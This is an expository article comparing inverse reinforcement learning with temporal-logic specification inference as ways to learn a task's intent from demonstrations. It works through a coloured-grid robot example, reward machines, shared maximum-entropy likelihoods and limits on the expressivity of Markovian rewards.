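# Temporal logic inference and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to learn intent from demonstrations

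## Two ways to learn a goal from demonstrations

In learning from demonstration, a machine learns how to behave from recordings of someone performing a task. The simplest methods copy the demonstrator's actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness of copying with a robot that has to drive across a city quickly. A robot that has learned to turn right at a particular junction may fail at a junction the expert never visited. If it has instead learned the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that nobody demonstrated.

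Two research traditions try to infer a goal from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) returns a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations and actions. Specification inference returns a property that a whole performance either satisfies or doesn't. This property is usually a formula in temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about the order of events. Either method can return the wrong goal. People who favour logic argue that its explicit structure guards against this, but it may only make the mistake easier to see.

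### Rewards and the behaviour they explain

Both traditions usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a table of probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) also includes in the MDP a reward function r(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each move, and a discount factor γ of at most 1, which shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.35.

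A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. A demonstration, or trace, is the sequence of states and actions that results when someone acts in the environment.

IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem as extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. Two of their three algorithms assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy. The other works from a finite set of traces, which is more realistic. For large state spaces, they write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as "this tile is red", so that the learner only has to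 find the weights.

The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy, is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's, and the reward function gives no information about the demonstrator's goal.

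*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), also describes a less obvious way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. Each state s is given an arbitrary number h(s). The reward for each move is then changed by adding the discounted expected value of h in the next state and subtracting h in the current one. Over a long path, the amount added at each step is cancelled at the next, leaving only the term for the starting state, which no action can change. The same policies are therefore optimal under both reward functions, even though the two may look completely different.

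An IRL method therefore needs another criterion for choosing among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Later methods use other criteria, often assuming that the demonstrator is more likely to take better actions but does not always take the best one.

### A robot on a coloured grid

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a small task that is useful for comparing the two approaches. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid and senses the colour of the tile beneath it. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it off. The robot must reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. If it steps on blue, it must then step on brown before it goes to yellow.

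The drying requirement makes the task non-Markovian. Whether stepping onto a yellow tile is right depends on whether the robot is wet, which cannot be determined from its position on the grid. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of history to remember: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has ever recharged while wet.

Writing such a task in logic requires propositions, which are named facts that are true or false in a given state. The propositions here are *yellow*, *red*, *blue* and *brown*. A labelling function maps each state to the propositions that hold there, so a water tile gets the label {*blue*}. The available propositions make up the learner's vocabulary, and no others can appear in a formula. In IRL, the reward features limit what the learner can express in the same way.

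Temporal operators then connect propositions across time. The forward-looking operators in the table below belong to linear temporal logic (LTL). Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer LTL specifications from behaviour in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the backward-looking operators.

| Operator | Written | Holds at a given step when | Example on the grid |
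|---|---|---|---|
| Next | X a | a holds one step later | X yellow: the next tile is a recharge tile |
| Always | G a | a holds now and at every later step | G ¬red: no lava from now on |
| Eventually | F a | a holds now or at some later step | F yellow: the robot will recharge |
| Until | a U b | b holds now or later, and a holds at every step before that | ¬yellow U brown: no recharging before drying |
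| Historically | H a | a has held at every step so far | H ¬red: no lava so far |
| Once | P a | a has held at least once so far | P blue: the robot has touched water |
| Since | a S b | b has held at some point, and a has held at every step after it | ¬blue S brown: no water since the last drying |

The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then". With these the requirement to recharge and avoid lava becomes

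H(¬red) ∧ P(yellow)

In English: at every step so far the robot has stayed off red, and at least once it has been on yellow. The drying rule is longer:

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

This formula means that, at every step so far, if the robot was on yellow and had ever touched blue, then it had not touched blue since it was last on brown. The complete task is the two formulas joined by "and".

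Writing the drying rule with forward-looking operators can change which traces it accepts. The formula G(blue ⇒ (¬yellow U brown)) says that whenever the robot touches water, it does not recharge until it has dried, and "until" requires that the drying take place. Suppose a robot recharges while dry, then steps into water, and the trace ends there. The backward-looking formula accepts this trace because the robot never recharged while wet, but the forward-looking formula rejects it because the robot never reached a brown tile after touching water.

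Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a specification as the set of traces, all of some fixed length, that count as success. One can also treat it as a reward of 1 for a whole trace in the set and 0 for any other. The learner searches a hypothesis class, which is the set of formulas it may return. In their grid experiment, a short grammar over the four colours generated 930 candidates for the missing rule. Some are odd, such as a requirement that the robot be wet before it enters lava.

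Signal temporal logic (STL) adapts LTL to measurements that vary continuously, such as speed or distance. It replaces propositions like *red* with inequalities like "distance to lava is greater than 0.5 metres", and its operators carry time limits, as in "always during the first ten seconds". STL can also measure by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula, whereas LTL only determines whether the trace satisfies it. If a robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from lava, a closest approach of 0.7 metres gives a margin of 0.2, and one of 0.4 metres gives a margin of −0.1.

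### Automata and reward machines

A formula about history is easier to use once it is converted to a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of memory states and moves between them as labels arrive. The states "dry", "wet" and "failed" are enough for the drying rule. The automaton starts in "dry" and moves to "wet" on a blue tile. From "wet", a brown tile takes it back to "dry" and a yellow tile takes it to "failed", where it stays. Each state of a product MDP combines the robot's position with the automaton's state, so a planner that uses one again has all the information it needs to choose the next action.

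Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, so Kasenberg and Scheutz translate each formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects a run according to which states it visits infinitely often. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this complication by fixing the length of the trace.

Toro Icarte and colleagues developed reward machines, which attach rewards to an automaton. In their example, an office robot must deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to another when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Reaching the office without coffee earns 0. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the episode ends with no reward. In the general definition, each state of the machine supplies a reward function, so a machine can also encode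 graded rewards.

A reward machine for the grid needs only two working states, "dry" and "wet". It gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches yellow in the dry state, and it ends the episode with no reward if the robot touches red, or touches yellow in the wet state. An IRL method could in principle learn this reward function if its hypothesis class included rewards with memory. The usual IRL hypothesis class does not, which is one reason to ask whether the logic or only the memory explains any difference found when comparing the two traditions.

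### Wrong goals and wrong assumptions

"Misspecification" has two meanings in this literature. One is a misspecified objective, which is a recovered reward or formula that rates some behaviour differently from what the demonstrator intended. Suppose the robot happens to stay clear of water in every recording on the grid. The learner may well return only H(¬red) ∧ P(yellow), which fits all the recordings but is also satisfied if the robot recharges while wet.

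Model misspecification occurs when the inference relies on a false assumption. Suppose the learner assumes that the demonstrator knows the whole map, but she has not noticed a recharge tile behind a wall and steers the robot to one farther away. An IRL method may then infer that the nearer tile is unattractive, so the false assumption about her knowledge produces a misspecified objective. In the water example, the learner's assumptions may all have been true, but the objective was wrong because the recordings were consistent with more than one objective.

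A model can reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards. Rawat and Rust discuss a common way to get a unique answer, which is to assume that the reward of one reference action in each state is already known. If the assumed values are wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, and the error may become apparent only when someone uses the rewards to predict behaviour under changed conditions.

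### What each side claims

Kasenberg and Scheutz criticise the use of IRL to learn moral and social behaviour in particular, because human instructors may find a reward function hard to understand and correct, and because some goals have a temporal structure too complex for a reward function to represent. The standard reply to the second point is to include the history in the state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues answer that the number of states then grows exponentially in general, and that a learner still considering many possible goals does not know which parts of the history to keep.

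They also argue that formulas are easier to combine than rewards. If a robot's reward is the sum of one reward for recharging and another for staying dry, its behaviour depends on their relative size and on the discount factor, and nobody has a principled way to set these. Joining two formulas with "and" involves no such choice. A trace scores 1 only if it satisfies both formulas, so if any achievable trace does, an agent that maximises the score has to do both tasks. If the rules conflict so that none does, every achievable trace scores 0, and the score can't be used to decide which rule to break, whereas a weighted sum of rewards would still rank the traces.

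That ranking is much of the case for IRL, because many goals are matters of degree. Drivers, for instance, trade off traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that researchers working with Google Maps data fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. It is hard to see how a yes-or-no formula could do the same. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that their specifications cannot express "run as fast as possible", but suggest that one can often recast such a goal. If a runner risks losing at every moment, then "win the race" is enough to make it hurry. This works for races, but someone has to find the right recasting for each new task.

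IRL's tolerance of noise is a less clear advantage. Early IRL methods required the expert to outperform every alternative by a margin, but real demonstrators make mistakes and care about things that the features leave out. Probabilistic versions of IRL handle this better, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also use a probabilistic model, in which the demonstrator sometimes fails. Imperfect demonstrations therefore do not rule out learning a logical formula.

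Proponents of inverse reinforcement learning and of temporal logic inference both claim that what they learn transfers to new situations. Gammelli and colleagues argue that the expert's policy may be wrong for a robot with a different body, whereas a reward function lets the robot find its own way to earn a high reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give a counterexample in which a learned reward leads a robot into lava after a small change to the grid it moves on.

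The remaining argument for IRL is that it can need fewer hand-made symbols. Someone had to define the grid robot's four colours, and without *brown*, none of the 930 candidates could have expressed the drying rule. Simple IRL methods similarly depend on hand-made features, but Rawat and Rust describe guided cost learning, a 2016 method in which a neural network learns the features as well as the reward. Such a network might pick out the brown tiles from raw camera images without anyone naming them. If its input were only the current image, it still could not determine whether the robot had been in the water.

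## What the two inference rules share and where they differ

IRL rewards usually lack memory because their designers write them as sums over single states. The inference doesn't require this. The standard probabilistic version of IRL and the method that learned the drying rule start from the same likelihood, but they differ in which rewards they allow and how they search through them.

### The shared likelihood

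Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each trace by its feature counts, such as the number of red tiles it crosses. Many probability distributions over traces would reproduce the demonstrators' average counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out, because any other would favour some traces for reasons the data do not supply. When actions have random outcomes, their approximate answer is

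Pr(ξ) = w(ξ) · exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Here ξ is a trace, w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities along it, R(ξ) is the sum of its rewards, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two traces are equally likely under the dynamics, a trace with one more unit of reward than the other is about 2.7 times as probable. Demonstrators can therefore make mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare.

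Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues keep this formula and replace R(ξ) with λφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) is 1 if the whole trace satisfies the logical formula and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ sets how strongly the demonstrators favour success. Because the reward can take only two values, simple algebra gives the fitted model.

Let W₁ be the total weight w(ξ) of all traces that satisfy the formula, and W₀ the total weight of the rest. Then Z = e^λ W₁ + W₀. The model has to reproduce the demonstrators' success rate p, so

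p = e^λ W₁ / Z and 1 − p = W₀ / Z

Solving these for e^λ/Z and 1/Z and substituting them into the likelihood gives w(ξ) · p/W₁ for a trace that succeeds and w(ξ) · (1 − p)/W₀ for one that fails. An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random would produce the trace with probability r(ξ) = w(ξ)/(W₁ + W₀), and would satisfy the formula with probability q = W₁/(W₁ + W₀). In those terms,

Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies the formula

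Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not

For N independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply. The r(ξ) terms are the same whichever formula is under test, so they drop out of any comparison. Taking the logarithm of what remains gives the score:

N · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. It is zero when the coins are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. A formula scores well if the demonstrators satisfy it much more often than a random agent would.

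Suppose there are ten demonstrations. Nine satisfy formula A, which random behaviour satisfies 30 per cent of the time. All ten satisfy formula B, which random behaviour satisfies 85 per cent of the time. The scores are

A: 9 ln(0.9/0.3) + ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 7.9

B: 10 ln(1/0.85) ≈ 1.6

If the two formulas were equally plausible beforehand, A is now about 550 times as probable as B, even though every recording satisfies B and not all satisfy A. On the grid, A might be "reach a recharge tile" and B might be "never recharge while wet". A wandering robot satisfies B whenever it fails to find a recharge tile, so satisfying B is weak evidence of intent.

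The demonstrators satisfy "not A" 10 per cent of the time and a random agent satisfies it 70 per cent of the time, so it gets the same score as A. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore exclude any formula that the demonstrators satisfy less often than a random agent would. Among the remaining formulas with the same p, the one with the lowest q scores highest, which biases the method towards over-strict formulas.

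IRL researchers often describe fitting as minimising a KL divergence. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), for example, uses the maximum-entropy likelihood and minimises the divergence between the expert's traces and the model's. Specification inference instead maximises a divergence from random behaviour, but both methods amount to maximum likelihood. The data fix the total divergence between the demonstrations and random behaviour, and each fitted formula accounts for part of it. The larger that part, the smaller the divergence left between the demonstrations and the model.

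### A different set of rewards

Specification inference of this kind is therefore IRL with a different hypothesis class. The class is narrower than usual because the reward for a trace can take only two values, and wider because the reward can depend on the whole history. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that almost any two values could replace the rewards 0 and 1 without changing the likelihoods, because the fit has to match the same success rate.

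An IRL method can also have memory and use more than two reward values. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer reward machines from demonstrations alone. They tested their method on the recharging grid, the coffee-delivery office and a new office where strong coffee earns 2 and weak coffee earns 1. An agent trained on the inferred rewards earned an average of 1.0, 0.68 and 2.0 on the three tasks, compared with 1.0, 0.55 and 1.37 for the deliberately noisy demonstrators. A yes-or-no formula could require strong coffee but could not also express that weak coffee is better than none.

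To get these results, Topper and colleagues told the learner how many memory states the machine had and which reward values were possible. They also tested each policy only in the grid where the demonstrations took place, so a wrong machine could have earned the same reward. More recent work gives the learner less help. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) study which trajectories are sufficient to learn a reward machine when the learner sees no rewards, machine states or labels, and they list inverse reinforcement learning among their keywords.

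The likelihood also varies within IRL. Topper and colleagues assume that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the expected future reward after that action and α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. Ziebart and colleagues show how this differs from weighting whole traces. If three equally good routes connect two places and two of them share their first road, weighting whole traces gives each route a probability of one third. Choosing action by action gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each.

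The difference was small on real journeys. Ziebart and colleagues used about 13,000 trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers and counted how often a predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the distance driven. Their model's predictions reached that level for 53.0 per cent of the test trips, compared with 50.8 per cent for the better of two versions of the action-by-action model.

### Bad luck and intentions

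The trace likelihood is flawed when actions have random outcomes, because it multiplies the probability of every successful trace by e^λ, including traces that succeed by luck. For formula A, e^λ is (0.9 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.1) = 21. Suppose a robot takes a step after which the wind determines, with equal chances, whether it succeeds or fails. The model gives success odds of 21 to 1, or about 95 per cent, as if the robot could influence the wind. Ziebart and colleagues accepted this approximation for IRL, assuming that random transitions have only a limited effect on behaviour.

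Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia correct the flaw with maximum causal entropy, a principle that Ziebart and others had already developed for IRL. The demonstrator's choices may depend on what has happened so far but not on chance events still to come. For a history ξ and an action a, they work backwards from the end of the trace:

Q(a, ξ) = the average of V over the possible next states

V(ξ) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(a, ξ)), or θφ(ξ) once the trace is complete

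π(a | ξ) = exp(Q(a, ξ) − V(ξ))

The averaging in the first line leaves the wind's probabilities unchanged. Only the robot's choices shift towards success, and they shift further as θ increases. A binary search finds the θ at which the policy succeeds as often as the demonstrators did.

The correction matters most for failed demonstrations. In the closed form derived above, q does not depend on the demonstrations, so a demonstration affects a formula's score only through whether it satisfies the formula. A failure therefore always lowers the score of a formula with p greater than q, even if the demonstrator did everything right. The causal model also accounts for which actions the demonstrator chose.

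Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested this with a single failed trace, in which the wind pushed the robot off course. They fixed the success rate at 0.9 and the chance of a slip at 1 in 32. Under the causal model, the true task was more than three times as likely as either of two component rules or random behaviour. Under the earlier model, the true task and those two rules were all less likely than random behaviour. The true task's log-likelihood relative to random behaviour was −3.17, slightly below the rules' −2.83 and −3.16.

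They also scored combinations of the grid robot's three rules against six demonstrations, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping and could not dry off in time.

| Candidate task | Log-likelihood relative to random behaviour |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge eventually | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
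| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

The complete task scores 12 higher than the next-best candidate, which is a factor of about 160,000. "Avoid lava" on its own scores worse than random behaviour, presumably because a robot with no other aim would have little reason to make these particular journeys. The experimenters supplied all eight candidates, including the right one, so the result supports the likelihood but gives little evidence that a learner could find the right formula among thousands.

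Kasenberg and Scheutz had already separated outcomes from intentions without using a likelihood. They define a trace's violation cost as the smallest discounted number of time steps that must be deleted for the rest to satisfy the formula. If the rule is "always avoid lava" and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a robot that is on lava at steps 4 and 5 has a cost of 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.25, and one that is on lava only at step 4 has a cost of about 0.66. A yes-or-no test would treat both traces as equal failures. A formula is good if the demonstrators' violation cost is far below that of a random agent.

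One version of the objective uses only the states that the demonstrator visited, and another uses the actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz compared them in a world with one good state and one bad state, where the action "try" reaches the good state 1 per cent of the time. The demonstrator always chose "try" and nearly always failed. The state-based objective gave the correct formula, "always good", the same score as "always false", which nothing can satisfy. The correct formula was among the best in only 2 of 20 runs with this objective, but in all 20 with the action-based one.

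Violation cost restores some of the gradation that a formula lacks, but it does not give odds. The A-against-B comparison produced a ratio that one could multiply by a prior belief about each formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead treat fit and brevity as separate objectives and let the designer choose among the formulas with the best trade-offs.

### Searching over weights and over formulas

A method has to find good candidates as well as score them. For a reward made of weighted features, Ziebart and colleagues use the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the demonstrators' average feature counts minus the counts the current model predicts. If the demonstrators cross 0.1 red tiles per trace and the model predicts 0.8, the gradient for red is −0.7, so the weight on red should go down. One backward and one forward pass through the MDP give the gradient for every feature. If each action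 has only one possible outcome, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, so following the gradient leads to the best weights. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their taxi model this way, with 22 features and more than 300,000 road segments.

Formulas have no such gradient, because replacing *brown* with *blue* in the drying rule changes the set of acceptable traces, and no formula lies halfway between the two versions. The number of formulas also grows exponentially with their length.

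Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduce the work by using implications between formulas. If one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one scores at least as well, so the learner can skip the looser one. This avoids many calculations of q, which can be very slow because they involve counting all the ways to satisfy a formula. In one experiment, the learner calculated q for only 172 of the 930 candidates.

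The shortcut requires the learner to know which formulas imply which others. Topper and colleagues allowed every reward machine of a given size, which produced millions of candidates and therefore trillions of pairs. They estimated that comparing all the pairs would take weeks or months, so they did not run the earlier method as a baseline. Instead, they used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate and keeps every improvement. It sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end, but does so less often as the search goes on. They ran it three times on each task and kept the best machine.

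Their method is IRL, but its search is as discrete as a search over formulas. Conversely, if someone supplies the memory states "dry" and "wet" in advance, the gradient method works on the product MDP, with features such as "on yellow while wet". Not knowing what the robot has to remember makes it difficult to learn either rewards or formulas.

The exponential growth in possible histories also means that evaluating a single candidate takes a lot of computation. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge identical branches of the tree of histories into a binary decision diagram, whose size grows at most linearly with the length of the trace. Their diagrams for the three grid rules had at most 1,913 nodes. They acknowledge that if the automaton is already known, an ordinary product MDP also avoids the exponential growth, although it is usually larger than the diagram. This works because the task needs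 little memory, and a reward machine with equally few states would benefit too.

Kasenberg and Scheutz search by genetic programming, which recombines and mutates parts of the best formulas over many generations. In a vacuum-cleaning world with only 77 states, a run with the action-based objective took about nine hours. The search never returned the formula that had generated the demonstrations, which roughly means "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". A simpler formula, "the room will always become clean again", fitted the demonstrations better. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could express both of their test tasks and that IRL would probably have found it faster.

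Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, found a way to use gradients in a discrete search. Their method, DISS, looks for an automaton that minimises

size(φ) + θ · surprise(φ)

The size is the number of bits needed to describe the automaton. The surprise is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the causal model, and θ here is the relative weight of the two terms. A larger automaton is preferred only if it explains the demonstrations well enough to offset its extra size.

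Suppose the current candidate is "avoid lava and recharge", and the demonstrator slips into water, walks to a brown tile and then heads for yellow. The detour is surprising because a direct path to yellow was available. DISS calculates how the surprise would change if the alternatives at each point along the trace became more or less valuable. These values vary continuously, so the surprise has a gradient with respect to them. Here, the gradient indicates that the direct path should be worth less, so DISS labels that path as a failure and uses a logic solver to find small automata that agree with all the labels so far. It then samples one, uses simulated annealing to decide whether to keep it, and repeats the process.

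When DISS was given the rules about lava and recharging, it found a probable automaton containing the drying rule in fewer than six rounds, from one incomplete demonstration. This took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for listing automata in order of size and 464 for a version of DISS that chose branching points at random. When all the rules had to be learned from two complete demonstrations, the times were 542, 617 and 764 seconds, in the same order. DISS also found more probable automata than either baseline. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues built both baselines as stand-ins for earlier methods, and they simplified the traces by ignoring white tiles and merging repeated colours.

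The learned automata still differed from the true one in places. Many of the differences involved colour sequences that the grid and the 15-step limit made impossible to distinguish, so some competing automata had exactly the same score.

Other searches over formulas don't model how the demonstrator chooses actions. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) assume that faulty sensors may have corrupted the recordings. They generate possible corrected versions of each trace and use an optimisation solver to find a minimal LTL formula consistent with at least one version of each. This approach shares much less with IRL because it requires consistency instead of using a likelihood.

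## Mathematical results on tasks that depend on history

Part of the case for logic is a proof that no reward function over grid cells alone can make a robot follow the drying rule. Such a reward makes the same moves optimal whether the robot is wet or dry. However, adding a little memory solves the problem, and that memory does not have to come from a logical formula.

### The drying rule without memory

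In one example, a corridor has a brown tile at the west end, a plain tile in the middle and a yellow tile at the east end, with a blue tile south of the plain one. The robot starts on blue and stops when it reaches yellow. It has to go north to the plain tile, west to the brown tile to dry off, back to the plain tile and then east. It must therefore leave the plain tile to the west on its first visit and to the east on its second.

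Let Q(s, a) be the largest expected total of discounted rewards the robot can get by taking action a in cell s and then acting optimally. If each reward depends only on the current move, Q does not depend on how the robot got to s. The best actions in a cell are those with the highest Q, so they are the same on every visit. If west is the only best action on the plain tile, the robot shuttles between plain and brown and never recharges. If east is the only best action, it recharges while wet. If the two are equally good, the correct route is optimal, but so are always going west from the plain tile and always going east from it. A reward over cells therefore cannot make the correct route optimal without also making a failure optimal.

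Choosing at random only partly solves the problem. A robot that goes west from the plain tile 99 per cent of the time will usually dry off before it recharges, but it will then need about a hundred more visits to the plain tile before it goes east. Whatever rewards are assigned to the cells, either always going west or always going east will earn at least as much as this policy, so a robot that maximises reward has no reason to adopt it.

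Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, used the same argument against IRL as a way to teach machines moral norms. In their example, an agent repeatedly passes through a middle state with exits to s₀ and s₂, and must leave for whichever one it did not just come from. Arnold and colleagues say that any policy that ignores where the agent came from will be wrong half the time, but half is the best such a policy can do in the long run. If it chooses s₂ with probability x on each visit, it obeys the norms on a fraction 2x(1 − x) of visits, which is at most one half. A policy that always takes the same exit is wrong on every visit except perhaps the first.

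The corridor proof assumes there is no deadline. If the episode lasts at most four moves, the best action can depend on how many are left. Rewards of 1 for each move onto brown and 3 for reaching yellow are then enough, without discounting, because drying off first earns 4 and going straight to yellow earns 3. The number of moves left can replace memory of whether the robot is wet, but only because a detour to the brown tile does a dry robot no harm. If wind could blow the robot into lava on the way to brown, a dry robot should go straight to yellow and a wet one should not, even with the same number of moves left.

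### A product MDP for the drying rule

In the product MDP, each state is a pair (s, m) of a cell and one of the drying automaton's memory states, "dry", "wet" or "failed". The transition probabilities are

Pr((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if m′ = δ(m, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

Here L(s′) is the set of propositions that hold in the new cell, and δ gives the automaton's next memory state. The robot moves exactly as before, and the automaton updates its memory after each move. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching yellow in the "dry" state and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values on the plain tile are now different for a wet robot and a dry one:

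| Robot on the plain tile | Value of going west | Value of going east |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.81 | 0 |
| Dry | 0.81 | 1 |

The wet robot goes west and the dry robot goes east.

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes this construction as a widely adopted solution for non-Markovian rewards, because ordinary reinforcement learning then works on the product. The product stays small when the task needs little memory. A grid with 64 cells gives 64 × 3 = 192 product states, whereas a robot with four moves has 4¹⁰, or more than a million, possible action histories after ten steps. The saving shrinks as the number of relevant facts grows. If a task depended on ten independent yes-or-no facts about the past, the product would have 64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536 states.

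### "Add it to the state"

Defenders of IRL can reply that the designer should have included wetness in the state. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, discuss this reply using a care robot that must remember whether a patient has given or withdrawn consent. They argue that it works only if the designer knows which parts of the history matter, records everything that might matter, or gives the robot a way to work out what to record.

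They say that knowing what to record is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm", which would make IRL unnecessary. This is an exaggeration, because a designer who records whether the robot is wet has not yet decided what a wet robot may do. The grid has five kinds of tile, including plain tiles, and a rule could allow or forbid each kind separately for wet and dry robots. Knowing to record wetness helps a lot, but the learner still has to use the demonstrations to choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules.

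Kasenberg and colleagues also argue that a designer who wants to record everything relevant would have to store the robot's entire trajectory. The robot would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from one situation to another. This is true if the norm could be anything. But a learner that searches over formulas restricts the possible norms through its vocabulary and the length of the formulas it considers, and the designer of an IRL system could use a similar restriction.

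For example, the designer could record the order in which the robot last touched each of the four colours. There are 65 possible orders, including those in which some colours are untouched, so the 64-cell grid would have 4,160 states. The robot is wet if it has touched blue and has not touched brown since, so the designer can determine wetness from these states without having thought of the drying rule. With ten colours, however, there are nearly ten million orders, and no such list could record how many times the robot had been in the water. The objection about trajectories is therefore much stronger for a robot in a hospital than for one on a small coloured grid.

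The remaining option is for the learner to work out the memory for itself. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that this is exactly what norm inference does, since each candidate formula comes with an automaton that stores the history it needs. They concede that other methods that learn extra state together with a reward could do the same, perhaps with the hidden states of a recurrent neural network. The reward-machine method of Topper and colleagues is one example. (When demonstrations are enough to determine such a machine is a separate question, which Shehab and colleagues have studied.)

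This concession settles most of the dispute. Arnold and colleagues had called the addition of morally relevant history "moral splitting" and treated it as external to IRL. If IRL means fitting a reward to a fixed set of states, then by definition it cannot learn the drying rule. The proof shows that the learner needs memory, and a formula is only one way to supply it. Kasenberg and colleagues still have one argument for logic, which is that people can read a formula, while a neural network's memory may be too opaque for ethical decisions.

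### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

Markovian rewards cannot express some tasks even when no behaviour involved depends on history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. A policy here assigns one fixed action to each state, so none of these policies could follow the drying rule in the corridor. They prove that, for each type of task, some environment has a task that no Markovian reward function realises. To realise a set of acceptable policies, a reward function must give them all the same value from the starting state and give every other policy a lower value.

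In one example, an agent has to choose a different action in each of two states, but it does not matter which action goes with which state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so choosing the same action twice is also optimal. Memory helps here too, because a reward could depend on whether the second choice differed from the first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes these as limits specifically on rewards that are Markovian in the same state space.

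Abel and colleagues also prove that, for any finite environment and any task of the three types, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a reward function that realises the task or determine that none exists. This holds if the reward can take infinitely many values. However, they show that for some tasks and sets of environments with the same states and actions, each environment has a reward that realises the task, but no single reward realises it in all of them.

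Whether a Markovian reward can express a task depends on what counts as expressing it. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal, such as one that gives 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove three theorems under a stricter standard, which requires the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the task does. They use this standard because a learning algorithm in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also distinguish better policies from worse ones among the rest.

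The theorem on multiple objectives concerns rules that rank policies by their expected return under each of several reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ. If any single Markovian reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does too. Apart from degenerate cases, this means that no single Markovian reward can reproduce the ranking given by rules such as "maximise whichever reward is lowest" or "get at least this much of R₁, then maximise R₂". A designer would use the second rule to have a robot keep its expected contact with lava below a limit and, within that limit, recharge as fast as possible.

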